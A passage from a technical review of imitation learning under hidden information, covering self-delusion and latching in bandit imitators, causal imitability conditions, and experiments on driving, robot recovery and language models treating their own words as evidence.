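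The table continues this illustration for an imitator that keeps pulling the same arm and getting nothing.

| Failures so far | Probability that the arm is best, conditioning | Chance of pulling it again | Probability that the arm is best, intervening | Chance of pulling it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 27% | 7.7% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% | 2.7% | 11% |
| 3 | 67% | 43% | 0.9% | 10% |
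| 5 | 89% | 54% | 0.1% | 10% |

With conditioning, each failure makes the imitator more likely to repeat the same action, which is called latching. The demonstrator also stayed with one arm through unlucky pulls, but it did so because that arm would yield reward in the long run, and the imitator copies this persistence without having the same reason.

Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of imitator three times, for twenty rounds each time. These are the arms the imitators pulled, with the best arm numbered 1.

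| Run | Conditioning | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 14431 11531 11411 11111 |
| 2 | 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 54534 53323 11155 11111 |
| 3 | 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 21115 45414 51111 14111 |

The first conditioning run pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times in all. The second settled on the best arm, which shows that latching onto an arm can look like competence when the early pulls happen to be good. All three intervening runs tried several arms and ended up mostly on arm 1.

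Three runs is a small sample, but the rates imply that a conditioning imitator will often stay stuck. Suppose it is already almost certain that a wrong arm is the best one, and pulls that arm 60% of the time and the best arm 10% of the time. By a hand calculation that averages over pulls and payouts, the odds of the wrong arm against the best one then grow by a factor of about 1.7 per round, so more experience tends to entrench the mistake. For an intervening imitator in the same position, those odds would fall to about 0.7 times their previous value each round, so more experience would correct the mistake.

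This problem gets worse when the demonstrator is better and eases when feedback is clearer. If the demonstrator pulled the best arm 90% of the time and each of the others 2.5%, one failure would raise the conditioning imitator's probability that its arm is the best from 20% to 75%. With the original demonstrator but payout rates of 95% and 5%, one failure would lower that probability from 20% to 7%.

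If the demonstrator had known no more than the imitator, $P(a \mid \theta)$ would have been the same for every $\theta$ and would have dropped out of the formula. Someone who has to find the best arm by trial and error chooses each pull based on earlier results, which the recordings include. An imitator trained on such a person can safely condition on its own actions and will copy real searching. For persistence, it therefore matters whether the people in the recordings kept going because they were finding something out or because they already knew it.

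### Hidden motives

Demonstrators also differ in what they want. Suppose half of the people at the jammed drawer want something valuable from it, such as a passport, and have a 5% chance of giving up after each failure. The other half want something trivial, such as a pen, and have a 50% chance. As before, the drawer never opens. The recordings don't show what anyone wanted, and the imitator can't see what is in the drawer. These figures are again an illustration worked by hand.

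After its first failure, the imitator gives up with a probability of 27.5%, the average of the two rates. If it continues, it has a longer history to predict from, and people who continue are more likely to want a passport. After it has continued three times, the probability that such a person wants a passport is

$$\frac{0.95^3}{0.95^3 + 0.5^3} = 0.873,$$

and the imitator gives up with a probability of $0.873 \times 5\% + 0.127 \times 50\% = 10.7\%$. After ten times, the figure is 5.1%. An observer would see a system that becomes more determined the longer it tries. Nobody in the recordings did that. Each person gave up at a constant rate, and the rate fell in the group as a whole only because the people who wanted pens left early.

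The lengths of the imitator's runs match the recordings overall. People who want a passport make 20 attempts on average and people who want a pen make 2, which gives an average of 11, and the imitator also averages 11. But only the people's effort depends on what is in the drawer. They make more than ten attempts 60% of the time when the drawer holds a passport, and about once in a thousand times when it holds only a pen. The imitator makes more than ten attempts in 30% of its runs in both cases.

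So two identical imitators can try identical drawers, and one can stop after two attempts while the other makes thirty, only because their first few random samples differed. The length of a run therefore reflects those samples rather than how much the imitator wanted the contents.

The drawer example differs from the bandit in a way that affects the choice of remedy. A hidden motive changes what people do but not how the drawer responds, so an imitator that conditions on its own actions reproduces the recorded distribution of attempts exactly. In the bandit, the hidden fact also determines the payouts, so the imitator's runs include long stretches on a bad arm that the demonstrator would almost never have produced.

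### Telling an imitator that it will succeed

People sometimes steer a sequence model by stating a successful result in advance, such as a high score at the start of the sequence, and letting the model predict the actions that go with it. Ortega and colleagues object that the person chose this result, so conditioning on it also creates false evidence.

In the drawer example, suppose some of the recorded drawers eventually opened. Nobody gave up in those recordings, because anyone who gave up left the drawer shut. An imitator conditioned on the drawer opening will therefore give up with probability zero, at least until it has failed more often than anyone in the recordings, even if its drawer is welded shut. Engineers who clone only the successful attempts will get the same result, even though nobody trained the imitator to value an open drawer.

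Stating success in advance can also make an imitator too cautious. Douglas and colleagues describe a card game in which a player lays down a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. The training data come from players who choose at random. Half of those who start with a heart win, but only a quarter of those who start with a diamond play two more, so two thirds of the winners started with a heart. A model that predicts from "this player wins" therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. When it starts with a diamond, it always plays the other two and wins. Overall it wins two thirds of its games, though it could win them all by always starting with a diamond.

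In the card game, the hidden information is who is playing. The model predicts its own later moves as if one of the random players would make them, so it tends to avoid plans that need several good moves in a row. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence, and they prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own actions reduces it.

### Thompson sampling

A model that has the right formula can avoid self-delusion by leaving out the false evidence. Ortega and colleagues show that it should draw its next action from

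$$P(a_{t+1} \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{1:t}),\, o_{1:t}),$$

where $a_{1:t}$ are its own actions so far and $o_{1:t}$ are their results. In practice, the model draws one possible state of the world according to its current probabilities, such as "arm 4 is best", and does what the demonstrator would do if that were true. It then updates on the result and draws again. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known method for problems in which a player must learn and earn at the same time.

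Ortega and Braun (2009) derived the rule in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* by asking how one system could stay as close as possible to a set of experts, each designed for a different environment, without knowing which environment it was in. If the system only had to watch, it would do best to weight the experts by how well each had predicted everything so far. Once the system acts, the weights should depend only on how well each expert predicted the observations. In their 2008 paper, they proved that, under what they call mild assumptions, its behaviour converges to that of the expert best suited to the actual environment.

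One limit is that the imitator learns only from results it happens to encounter and never seeks information that its demonstrators already had. If the boxes in the frog game had glass lids under a cloth, a sensible player who didn't know where the prize was would lift the cloth first. The demonstrators all knew where the prize was and never lifted the cloth, so an imitator that acts like a randomly drawn demonstrator won't lift it either.

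Another limit appears when observations never reveal the hidden variable, as with motives at the drawer. Under the method in *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013), the imitator samples the hidden variable again at every time step and doesn't treat past actions as evidence. If the drawer never opens, the imitator observes nothing that favours the passport over the pen, so the two stay equally probable and it has a 27.5% chance of giving up after each failure. It averages 3.6 attempts, against 11 for the people it imitates. Ignoring past actions as evidence fixes latching in the bandit, but here it removes most of the persistence that the imitator should have copied.

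An imitator could instead draw a motive once at the start and keep it, which gives the same run lengths as conditioning. How a past action should be treated therefore depends on whether the hidden variable affects only what demonstrators do or also how those actions turn out. Real demonstrators usually have both private motives and private knowledge, and recorded actions don't come with labels that separate the two.

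### Asking the demonstrator

Thompson sampling needs a list of possible worlds and the demonstrator's policy in each, which nobody has for a driver or a novelist. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose counterfactual teaching, which trains an ordinary network to behave as if it had them. The network acts, and the attempt continues from whatever it did. At each step, a demonstrator who knows the hidden fact names the action he or she would have taken. The loss penalizes the network for having given that action a low probability, but not for the action it took.

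The bandit shows why this works. In training attempts where the network pulled arm 3 first and won nothing, arm 3 is best only 7.7% of the time, because the network chose without knowing the best arm. The demonstrator therefore names arm 3 about 14% of the time, and the network learns to give it that probability. In recordings where the demonstrator pulled arm 3 first and won nothing, arm 3 was best 33% of the time, and the demonstrator pulled it again 27% of the time. The network and the loss can be the same in both cases, so whether the network learns to condition or to intervene depends on whether the demonstrator or the network chose the first arm.

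An older method, DAgger, also has a demonstrator label the learner's own attempts, but it does this to correct small errors that lead the learner into situations the recordings don't cover. A learner that predicted the demonstrator perfectly would have little use for it. Ortega and colleagues point out that hidden information causes a different kind of error, which remains no matter how good the network is or how many recordings it trains on.

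Counterfactual teaching is hard to provide because someone who knows the hidden fact must be available throughout training and must say what to do in situations they would never have got into. A language model is trained on the writing of millions of people, most of whom nobody can ask, so counterfactual teaching can only be a supplement.

### What recordings leave open

The same thing can't be done with recordings, though it would take much less work. Suppose the demonstrator in a recording opened box 1 and the network picks box 2. The recording doesn't show what was in box 2 that day. Switching to a recording in which the demonstrator did open box 2 gives the wrong answer, because the prize was in box 2 on that occasion. Ortega and colleagues stress that more data would not solve this. In the bandit, a large enough collection contains every possible sequence of pulls and payouts, but among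 the recordings of any one sequence, the best arm varies in the proportions that a knowing demonstrator would produce.

The recordings also fit more than one causal explanation. Suppose a conjurer slips the prize into whichever box the player chooses. The recordings would look the same, with a prize every time. But in the conjurer's game the model would be right to predict a prize after its own choice, because the choice determines where the prize goes. No amount of recorded play can show which game produced it, so choosing between them requires an assumption.

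Sometimes the assumption is easy to make. If engineers assume that each bandit recording has a single best arm and that the rates never change, they could in principle estimate the rates from long recordings and then leave out the factor for the imitator's own actions. It is much less clear what to assume for a task where nobody can list what the demonstrators might have known, and Ortega and colleagues describe the general problem as open.

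*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) shows that the trouble can persist even if the imitator can see the hidden fact once it starts work. For example, a cabinet might have two drawers and a red or blue label that shows which one to open. In the recordings, which omit the label, people opened the left drawer 70% of the time and the right one 30%. The imitator can see the label but has to work out what it means. Red must mean left if 70% of the labels were red when the recordings were made, and right if only 30% were. The recordings would look identical in both cases, so the imitator can't tell from them which drawer red means.

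An imitator that doesn't know how common each label was therefore has two candidate rules, one always right and the other always wrong. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that this failure is possible whenever the hidden fact doesn't affect how the situation develops and may have become more or less common. The recordings are then useless for imitation unless the imitator also knows something about the label frequencies or about which results are good. But if the hidden fact doesn't affect how good a result is, every rule that reproduces the recorded frequencies is as good as the demonstrator's. They also show that access to rewards makes the recordings useful again, since even a few scored attempts at the cabinet would reveal what red means.

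### Which tasks an imitator can match

A more general approach is to draw a causal diagram of the task, with an arrow from each quantity to whatever it directly affects, and ask whether imitation can succeed in every world that fits the diagram. Zhang and colleagues call the demonstrator's performance imitable if one can compute, from the recorded probabilities, a policy that gives the imitator the same distribution of results as the demonstrator in every such world.

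Their example of the motorway footage without tail lights fails this test. In a simplified version, every variable is 0 or 1. The driver's correct action depends on the visible traffic and on the tail light of the car in front, which is on or off with equal probability. The driver sees the light and always acts correctly. In the footage, both actions are equally common in every visible situation. An imitator that copies those frequencies perfectly is right half the time, and no policy that can't see the light does better.

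Zhang and colleagues prove that, given only the diagram, performance is imitable if and only if the imitator can see a set of quantities $Z$ for which

$$(Y \perp X \mid Z) \ \text{ in } \ \mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}.$$

Here $X$ is the action, $Y$ is the result, $\mathcal{G}_{\underline{X}}$ is the diagram with the arrows out of the action removed, and $\perp$ denotes independence. The condition holds when, leaving aside what the action causes, the demonstrator's choice carries no information about the result beyond what $Z$ provides. Cloning the demonstrator's choices given $Z$ will then work. The tail light breaks the condition because it influences both the driver's choice and whether that choice turns out well. If it influenced only the choice, cloning would succeed.

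An imitator that can't see the demonstrators' motives can still match the lengths of their runs, because motives affect those lengths only through the demonstrators' choices. It can't match whether the effort was worth making, because that also depends directly on the motives.

The condition is strict because it must hold in every world that fits the diagram. Zhang and colleagues show that an imitator can sometimes do better by using the actual recorded probabilities. In one of their examples, the demonstrator succeeds 82% of the time by varying the action with a hidden quantity. The imitator can also see an intermediate effect of the action, and can use it to calculate what each action would lead to. Always taking the same action also succeeds 82% of the time, so the imitator can match the demonstrator's results without copying its behaviour.

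For tasks with several actions, copying each step correctly may not be enough. In *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022) construct a case with two hidden coin tosses. The demonstrator knows the first toss and plays it as the first move. A visible signal then shows whether the two tosses differ, and the demonstrator repeats the signal as the second move. Together, the two moves cancel out the first toss and leave the second, which is the result needed to win. An imitator sees the same signal and can copy the second move perfectly, but that move works only if the first move matched the first toss. The imitator has to guess the first move, so it wins only half the time.

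Kumor and colleagues extend the condition to such sequences and prove that the extended version is also necessary and sufficient. An imitator that cannot copy an early move properly can still meet the condition if later moves make the early one irrelevant. A task that lets the imitator start again after a mistake is therefore easier to imitate than one in which early mistakes have lasting effects.

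They also give an example in which the problem disappears. A driver reacts to car horns, and the imitator has no microphone. The horns depend entirely on the positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side, so an imitator with cameras on all of them can work out when a horn would sound and drive as well as the person. Without the side camera, it is right only half the time. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about self-delusion. Once observations reveal the hidden variable, conditioning on the imitator's action and intervening on it give the same answer, because the action provides no further information about that variable. For this reason, they expect self-delusion to be negligible in many practical domains.

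Extra observations can also make an imitator worse. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a simulated ant robot in a maze, where the expert knows which way the robot is facing. The imitator has only a compass, and wind both disturbs the compass and pushes the robot. During training, the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, so an ordinary imitator learns to turn by the compass. When the wind pattern changes, it steers into walls, and an imitator that ignores the compass does better. This error differs from self-delusion, in which the imitator is misled by its own actions rather than by an instrument, but in both cases the imitator relies on a correlation that held only because of something it couldn't see.

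All of these conditions require knowing the causal diagram, and they are hard to apply to long tasks. Tagor and colleagues say the condition for sequences is infeasible to compute over a thousand or more steps, so they approximate it by considering only a fixed number of recent steps at a time. The approximation is correct if no influence lasts longer than that window and the causal structure stays the same over time. A demonstrator's motive may last for the whole attempt, which would break the first assumption.

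### Language models

Ortega and colleagues illustrate self-delusion in language models with an imagined conversation in which a customer asks a fast-food chatbot what is on the menu. The chatbot answers cheeseburgers. The customer says that the menu has tacos instead, and the chatbot agrees. When the customer asks again, it answers cheeseburgers. In their account, the chatbot's first answer went into its context as if someone who had read the menu had written it.

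The example fits the theory only loosely. By the second question, the context contains one statement in favour of cheeseburgers and two in favour of tacos, one of them the chatbot's own. A model that conditioned on all three would probably favour tacos. Douglas and colleagues give an example that fits better. A model answering a question about a research paper has no information about who wrote it and guesses "Maxwell". The text it has to continue now attributes the paper to Maxwell. People who write such texts have usually looked at the title page, so the model goes on to treat Maxwell as the author. It becomes more confident in its guess without learning anything about the paper, much as the bandit imitator became more confident in arm 3.

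In principle, a model could learn to treat its own words as interventions and the user's words as evidence. Ortega and colleagues note that it would then have to learn every word in two forms, because either party might produce it. With only two possible symbols, there are 8 histories of length three, but 64 if each symbol may come from either side. Current chat formats mark which turns the model wrote, but this helps only if training has taught the model to discount those turns as evidence. Fine-tuning on answers by well-informed people teaches it to rely on them instead, because in those examples the assistant's earlier words were evidence of what their author knew.

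The size of this effect on a language model's persistence should depend on whose attempts the model learned from. Someone who writes up a polished solution already knows how it ends, and each step reflects that knowledge. A model that copies the steps can commit to a method as firmly as the writer did, without comparable reason to think the method will work. Someone who writes while working through an unfamiliar fault chooses each attempt largely from results already on the page. A model trained on that kind of text has far less hidden information to misjudge, and should be readier to try something else when one of its own attempts fails.

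## Experiments with bandits, vehicles and robots

The theory of self-delusion predicts that an imitator will repeat its own early choices if its demonstrators knew something it can't see, and that it will do so less when feedback is clear or the demonstrators are unreliable. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, using a version of the five-armed bandit. As before, only the demonstrator knows which arm is correct. It pulls that arm with probability $1-\epsilon_{\text{exp}}$, and otherwise pulls one of the other four at random. After each pull, a signal shows whether the arm was correct, but the signal is false with probability $\epsilon_{\text{obs}}$. The imitator sees the pulls and the signals.

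The researchers varied both error rates and ran two imitators for 2,000 steps at each setting, averaging over 100 trials. The off-policy imitator predicts the demonstrator's next pull from the whole history, as behavioral cloning would train it to do, so it counts its own pulls as evidence. The on-policy imitator counts only the signals as evidence. It ended up as accurate as the demonstrator at every setting where the task can be solved, meaning all but $\epsilon_{\text{obs}} = 0.5$, where the signals carry no information.

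The off-policy imitator matched the demonstrator at some settings and failed completely at others, and a small change in either error rate could switch the outcome. Where it failed, it picked an arm at random on the first step and kept repeating it, even after 2,000 steps of signals that pointed to another arm. It was therefore right in one trial out of five, which is chance level.

A hand calculation shows why the change is so abrupt. For the off-policy imitator, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that this arm is correct, rather than some other given arm, by $4(1-\epsilon_{\text{exp}})/\epsilon_{\text{exp}}$. A negative signal multiplies the same odds by $\epsilon_{\text{obs}}/(1-\epsilon_{\text{obs}})$. As long as signals are true more often than false, an imitator that is already convinced of a wrong arm will tend to stay convinced if

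$$\frac{4(1-\epsilon_{\text{exp}})}{\epsilon_{\text{exp}}}\cdot\frac{\epsilon_{\text{obs}}}{1-\epsilon_{\text{obs}}} > 1,$$

which means that choosing the arm counts for more than failing with it counts against. Just above this boundary the odds of the wrong arm drift upwards, just below it they drift downwards, and over 2,000 steps even a slow drift leads to near certainty.

If the demonstrator errs 40% of the time, a pull multiplies the odds by 6, and the imitator can latch permanently when more than one signal in 7 is false. If the demonstrator errs only 10% of the time, a pull multiplies the odds by 36, and the imitator can latch when more than one signal in 37 is false. So when a tenth of the signals are false, an imitator eventually finds the correct arm if its demonstrator errs 40% of the time, but can stay stuck on a wrong one if its demonstrator errs 10% of the time. Swamy and colleagues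 likewise saw that the more mistakes the demonstrator made, the noisier the signals could be before the off-policy imitator failed.

Both of these imitators computed their probabilities from exact formulas, so the experiment doesn't show that a trained network would behave the same way. Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, tested whether one would on the original bandit of Ortega and colleagues. They used ordinary cloning to train a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of what has happened so far. They generated new demonstrations for every training update so that the network could not memorize a small set. On the demonstrator's sequences, the network's probability of choosing the best arm closely followed the formula for an imitator that conditions on past actions. Because it had learned the recordings well, it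 still followed that formula when it pulled the arms itself, and so did much worse than the demonstrator.

### Repetition in driving and running

Engineers who trained models to imitate human drivers noticed the models repeating their own actions long before anyone explained the repetition with hidden information. Swamy and colleagues cite a 2006 report by Urs Muller and others of an imitator that tended to repeat its last steering action. Two groups reported the same for braking in 2017 and 2018, and another did for acceleration in 2019. A self-driving car usually perceives less of a scene than a human driver does. The standard remedy is to give the model a history of earlier observations and actions, but this also lets the model copy its own last action.

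A network could learn to repeat the previous action even if it saw everything the demonstrator saw. A driver waiting at a red light holds the brake for hundreds of video frames, so repeating the previous action predicts the driver's behavior correctly in almost every frame. Some researchers call the result of learning this shortcut the copycat problem.

Swamy and colleagues tested the effect of history directly, using two simulated robots. The first, HalfCheetah, has two legs and earns reward for running at a target speed that changes from one attempt to the next. The demonstrator sees the target speed, but the imitator sees only whether it is running too fast or too slow. The second, Ant, has four legs, and its imitator can't see the target speed for the first 200 steps. A robot can earn at most one point per step, and the recorded attempts lasted up to 1,000 steps. The demonstrators scored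 560 on HalfCheetah and 300 on Ant.

The imitators learned either by cloning from 25 recorded attempts or by DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels the learner's own attempts. Each method had one version that saw only the current state and another that saw the last five states and the last four actions. On both robots, adding history lowered the cloned imitator's average score, although the history contained clues to the target speed. DAgger's score did not drop sharply with history, and its predictions of the demonstrator's actions eventually became more accurate with history than without. When the Ant's target speed appeared at step 200, errors fell for every method, and most for the on-policy methods.

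Their theory partly explains the difference. They prove that an on-policy imitator's average shortfall over a long attempt is limited by the errors it still makes late in the attempt, multiplied by how much worse the demonstrator does when it has to recover from a mistake. The limit for an off-policy imitator adds up every error from the first step onwards, including the early errors that an imitator inevitably makes if it has to guess at the start.

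The robot experiments measured scores and prediction errors but did not count repeated actions, so latching is an interpretation of the results. With only 25 recordings, the network might also have learned the copycat shortcut. Vuorio and colleagues' experiments make that less likely because they supplied unlimited demonstrations and compared each imitator with an "oracle" trained in the same way but able to see the hidden variable. One task was a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls were sometimes swapped. Only the demonstrator knew about the swap. The other tasks were a two-legged runner with a hidden target speed and a four-legged robot with a hidden destination.

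The ordinary imitator did much worse than the oracle on all three tasks. The two differed only in their access to the hidden variable, so a shortage of recordings can't account for the gap. The researchers had also added noise to the simulations, which made the demonstrator's actions a more reliable clue to the hidden variable than the craft's response. When an imitator fires the wrong engine, it should learn from the way the craft tilts that the controls are swapped. But if it has learned to rely on recorded actions, it takes its own choice of engine as evidence that the controls are not swapped.

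### When a history of past actions helps

A history contains what the imitator did and how the world responded. Vuorio and colleagues argue that cloning with a history works well when most of the evidence about the hidden variable is in the world's responses, and badly when most of it is in the demonstrator's actions. Their example is a self-driving car that learns from drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down when they expect ice. The car doesn't have the forecast, so it may treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice. The problem is also severe if the hidden variable always affects the demonstrator but affects the world only in some places, such as when only the bridges are icy.

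Their remedy trains the imitator to infer the hidden variable only from how the environment responds to actions. The imitator first acts in the environment, and a second network learns to infer the variable from this experience by predicting what will happen next. Because the imitator chose its actions without knowing the variable, the network has to rely on their consequences. The researchers then apply the network to the demonstrator's recordings and train the imitator to copy the demonstrator's actions given the inferred value. The trained imitator keeps updating its estimate of the variable and acts on it, much as in Thompson sampling.

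On the bandit, this method closely matched the formula for an imitator that treats its actions as interventions. It did as well as DAgger on two of the three control tasks and nearly as well on the four-legged robot, which can set off in the wrong direction before it has enough clues to its destination. Unlike DAgger, it needs no demonstrator during training, but it must practise in the environment, and practice alone was not enough. Vuorio and colleagues also tested GAIL, which rewards an imitator for behaviour that a second network can't distinguish from the demonstrator's. In theory such methods can also cope with hidden information, but GAIL did worse than ordinary cloning on two of the three tasks.

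In principle, the imitator could do without the practice as well. Vuorio and colleagues prove this for the case where the hidden variable stays fixed within each recording and there are infinitely many recordings of infinite length, in each of which the demonstrator takes every action in every situation infinitely often. The imitator could then learn from each recording how the world behaved on that occasion, find the recordings that match its own experience, and copy the demonstrators in those. Real recordings are very different, partly because a demonstrator who knows which drawer contains the key spends little time on the others.

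Some influences on recorded actions are hidden from the demonstrator too. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use the example of airline tickets. The experts who set an airline's profit margins know about holidays and other events that are missing from the data. The final price also depends on fluctuating operating costs, which the experts don't know when they set the margin. An imitator should try to infer the events from history, because the experts acted on them, but it should not copy the effect of the costs.

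This matters for persistence because such noise often lasts for several steps. If a gust pushes a drone to the left for a few seconds, the recording may look as if the pilot kept choosing to go left. An imitator can then learn to keep going left, although no one intended it.

Shao and colleagues remove the noise by assuming that it dies out within $k$ steps. They look for a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

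$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}\right] = 0,$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded action and $h_t$ is the history up to that point. The equation requires the policy's actions to agree with the recorded ones on average, given only what had happened up to $k$ steps earlier. The present noise is unrelated to anything that old, so it averages out, while the older history can still contain clues to what the demonstrator knew.

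They tested the method on a simulated version of the ticket example with 40 recordings of 500 steps each. Ordinary cloning scored close to a random policy, and cloning with a history did no better. A method that removed the noise but ignored the experts' knowledge did better than either, and their method, which dealt with both, did best. Results on three simulated walking and running robots were similar. The advantage of their method shrank as $k$ grew, because it then has to rely on older history. At $k = 20$ on the ticket task, it did about as well as the method that ignored the experts' knowledge.

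History therefore helps under fairly demanding assumptions. Vuorio and colleagues assume that the hidden variable stays fixed throughout an attempt, which they admit may not suit a car that drives through many different stretches of road. Shao and colleagues allow it to change, but they assume that the noise adds to the intended action and that engineers know a large enough value of $k$. They acknowledge that data generally can't confirm that value.

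### Robots that have seen only success

An imitator can sometimes see the demonstrator fail and recover, as when a robot operator drops a block, backs off and picks it up again. Such sequences are rare in robot data because operators usually aim to record clean successes. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used collection of robot demonstrations, and found a recovery in only 3.68% of the episodes.

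Many current robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *FoRe* (2026) suggests why such a model may fail to retry if it has learned only from successes. In every successful recording, once the gripper has closed and the arm has lifted, the robot is holding the object and carries it to its destination. After a failed grasp, the arm may be in much the same position, so a model that relies too heavily on the arm's position may go on to the carrying stage with nothing in the gripper. In the game with the frog, an imitator similarly expected a prize because every recording contained one. Here, though, the model could correct the mistake because the camera shows the empty gripper.

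Tests of robots trained by imitation have often found that they repeat themselves. According to *VLCP* (2026), once a model called VLA-0 began to fail, it typically stalled or made the same error again, such as closing the gripper just behind the object. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measured how often four imitation-trained policies recovered from a failure without help. π0.5 recovered from 30.77% of its failures, Wall-X from 20.51%, ACT from 6.45% and SmolVLA from 3.23%. On a colour-sorting task, ACT never succeeded and fell into a repetition loop in 19 episodes. The four policies differ in many ways besides the recordings they were trained on, so we can't tell from these figures why some recovered more often.

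Hu and colleagues describe a more determined-looking attempt by a policy they trained only on full demonstrations of a simulated two-armed assembly task. In this unusually long attempt, the arms kept pressing with excessive force until the part went in. They never backed off or tried anything else, so this was repetition, like that of William James's iron filings.

### Recording the recoveries

Hu and colleagues propose RaC, a method that adds recoveries to the recordings without changing the imitation objective. They first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. An operator then watches the robot and takes control when it seems about to fail. The operator must move the robot back to a familiar earlier position (recovery) and then complete the current stage of the task (correction), which ends the episode. After each round of interventions, the researchers retrain the policy on everything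 collected so far.

They expected this to work because returning to a starting position is usually easier than completing a delicate step. Suppose a task has five stages and each attempt at a stage succeeds 80% of the time. With one attempt per stage, the robot completes the whole task 33% of the time. If it can always back off after a failure and try that stage once more, it completes the task 82% of the time with the same skill at each stage.

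One of the RaC tasks, hanging a shirt, has five stages. Trained on five hours of data, the RaC policy completed it in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system, ALOHA Unleashed, had reached 75% on a similar task after about 89 hours of demonstrations. This comparison is rough because the equipment differed, but on the robot used for RaC, the method was also at least twice as data-efficient as training on more full demonstrations.

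The comparison with HG-DAgger comes closest to varying only the share of recoveries. In HG-DAgger, operators also take over but follow no rule about how to help, and they mostly continued with the task. Their data contained 3 to 10 frames of correction for every frame of recovery, compared with 1 or 2 under RaC, and the resulting policies did worse. The recoveries don't account for the whole difference, because RaC's rule of ending the episode after each intervention also helped in a separate test.

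Hu and colleagues also counted recoveries in the successful attempts of policies from different training rounds. Policies with more recoveries per attempt had higher success rates, and the relationship was roughly linear. But later policies had also trained on more data of every kind, so it is unclear how much of their success came from retrying. A more direct test would prevent a trained policy from retrying and measure how far its success rate falls.

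In *EgoRecovery*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of recoveries from the effect of more data. They trained robots on four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a brush into a cup, and started some trials with something already gone wrong. They also filmed people doing the tasks by hand, from a first-person view, because people can record recoveries about ten times as fast this way as by operating a robot. Each percentage in the table comes from 80 trials.

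| Training data | Success from a normal start | Success from a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50 robot successes | 37.5% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, 300 human successes | 45.0% | 0% |
| 50 robot successes, 300 human recoveries | 42.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 robot successes, 50 robot recoveries | 56.3% | 52.5% |
| The same robot data, 300 human successes | 63.8% | 65.0% |
| The same robot data, 300 human recoveries | 71.2% | 71.2% |
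| The same robot data and human recoveries, full method | 80.0% | 85.0% |

Adding 300 human successes improved the robot's results from a normal start, but it still never recovered from a failure. Adding 50 robot recoveries raised its success after a failure from 0% to 52.5%. Films of human recoveries helped little on their own, presumably because they show when to back off and try again but not how to do it with a gripper.

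The full method includes a "recovery gate", a part of the network that predicts from the robot's current observations whether a correction is needed. The researchers trained it on recordings in which they had marked where each recovery ended. With the gate always on, success from a normal start fell from 80% to 70%, so it matters that the robot corrects itself only when something is wrong. It is unusually clear why this robot tries again, since it has learned to recognize the situations people marked as failures and to make the movements people made in them.

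*Recova* (2026) trains one policy for the task and another for recovery, and a supervising software agent watches the robot, chooses a recovery, checks that it has worked and resumes the task. On real robots, further DAgger-style training raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. Most of the improvement came before the robots had separate recovery skills. The supervising agent also decides when to try again, so the robot's persistence can't be attributed to the imitating policies alone. The same is true of the system that *VLCP* proposes, which rewrites its own control program after seeing what happened. It recovered in 27.3% of the 55 episodes that included a failed grasp.

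### Memory and unfamiliar failures

The bandit imitators repeated themselves because their demonstrators knew too much, and many of the robots did so because their recordings contained too few failures. In both cases, researchers could change the behaviour by changing the demonstrations, while still training the imitator to match a demonstrator. It was enough to use a bandit demonstrator that made more mistakes and to include 50 recordings of recoveries in the robots' training data.

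The two sets of experiments also differ in memory, which makes them harder to compare. The RaC policy chooses its movements from the current camera images and the current state of the robot's arms, and keeps no record of earlier attempts. It therefore can't latch by treating its own past actions as evidence. It also can't count its failures, so it can't respond to nine failed attempts by changing its method. If a failure leaves the scene unchanged, the policy chooses its next movement with the same probabilities as before. A bandit imitator without memory wouldn't latch either, but it would keep pulling arms at random and never find the best one.

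This limits how much the robots can vary their means. They can back off before a second attempt, which the iron filings cannot do, but the second attempt may be the same movement from a better position. A person who had failed nine times might fetch a tool, but a policy trained on short recoveries has no recording of that to copy.

It is also unclear how far copied recoveries extend to new kinds of failure. Ge and colleagues tested varied failures, but only from the same family as those in the robot's training data. They limit their conclusions to such failures and expect that a robot would still need its own recordings to learn qualitatively new recovery skills. When none of *Recova*'s recoveries fits a failure, a person demonstrates a solution and the system trains on it. Hu and colleagues tested from a wide range of starting positions, which shows some robustness, but a new starting position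 is a milder test than a disturbance absent from the recordings.

These experiments don't settle whether any of the systems has a goal. Copying is enough to explain why robots began to recover once their recordings included recoveries. But a robot that never recovers might still have the goal of stacking the cubes and lack the skill. Latching is equally ambiguous, because a player who wants the best arm and wrongly believes it is arm 3 will also keep pulling arm 3. A more informative test would use a failure that the robot has the skill to fix but that the recorded recovery would make worse. For example, the brush might be caught on the cup in such a way that backing off, as in the recordings, would tip the cup over, while pushing gently would free the brush. A robot that only copies its demonstrators would probably back off.

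## Experiments with language models trained on recorded reasoning

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering leave a fuller record of failure and recovery than robot operators do. The written reasoning is a trajectory in which each token is an action. A model shows persistence when it checks a step, goes back to an earlier one or tries another approach.

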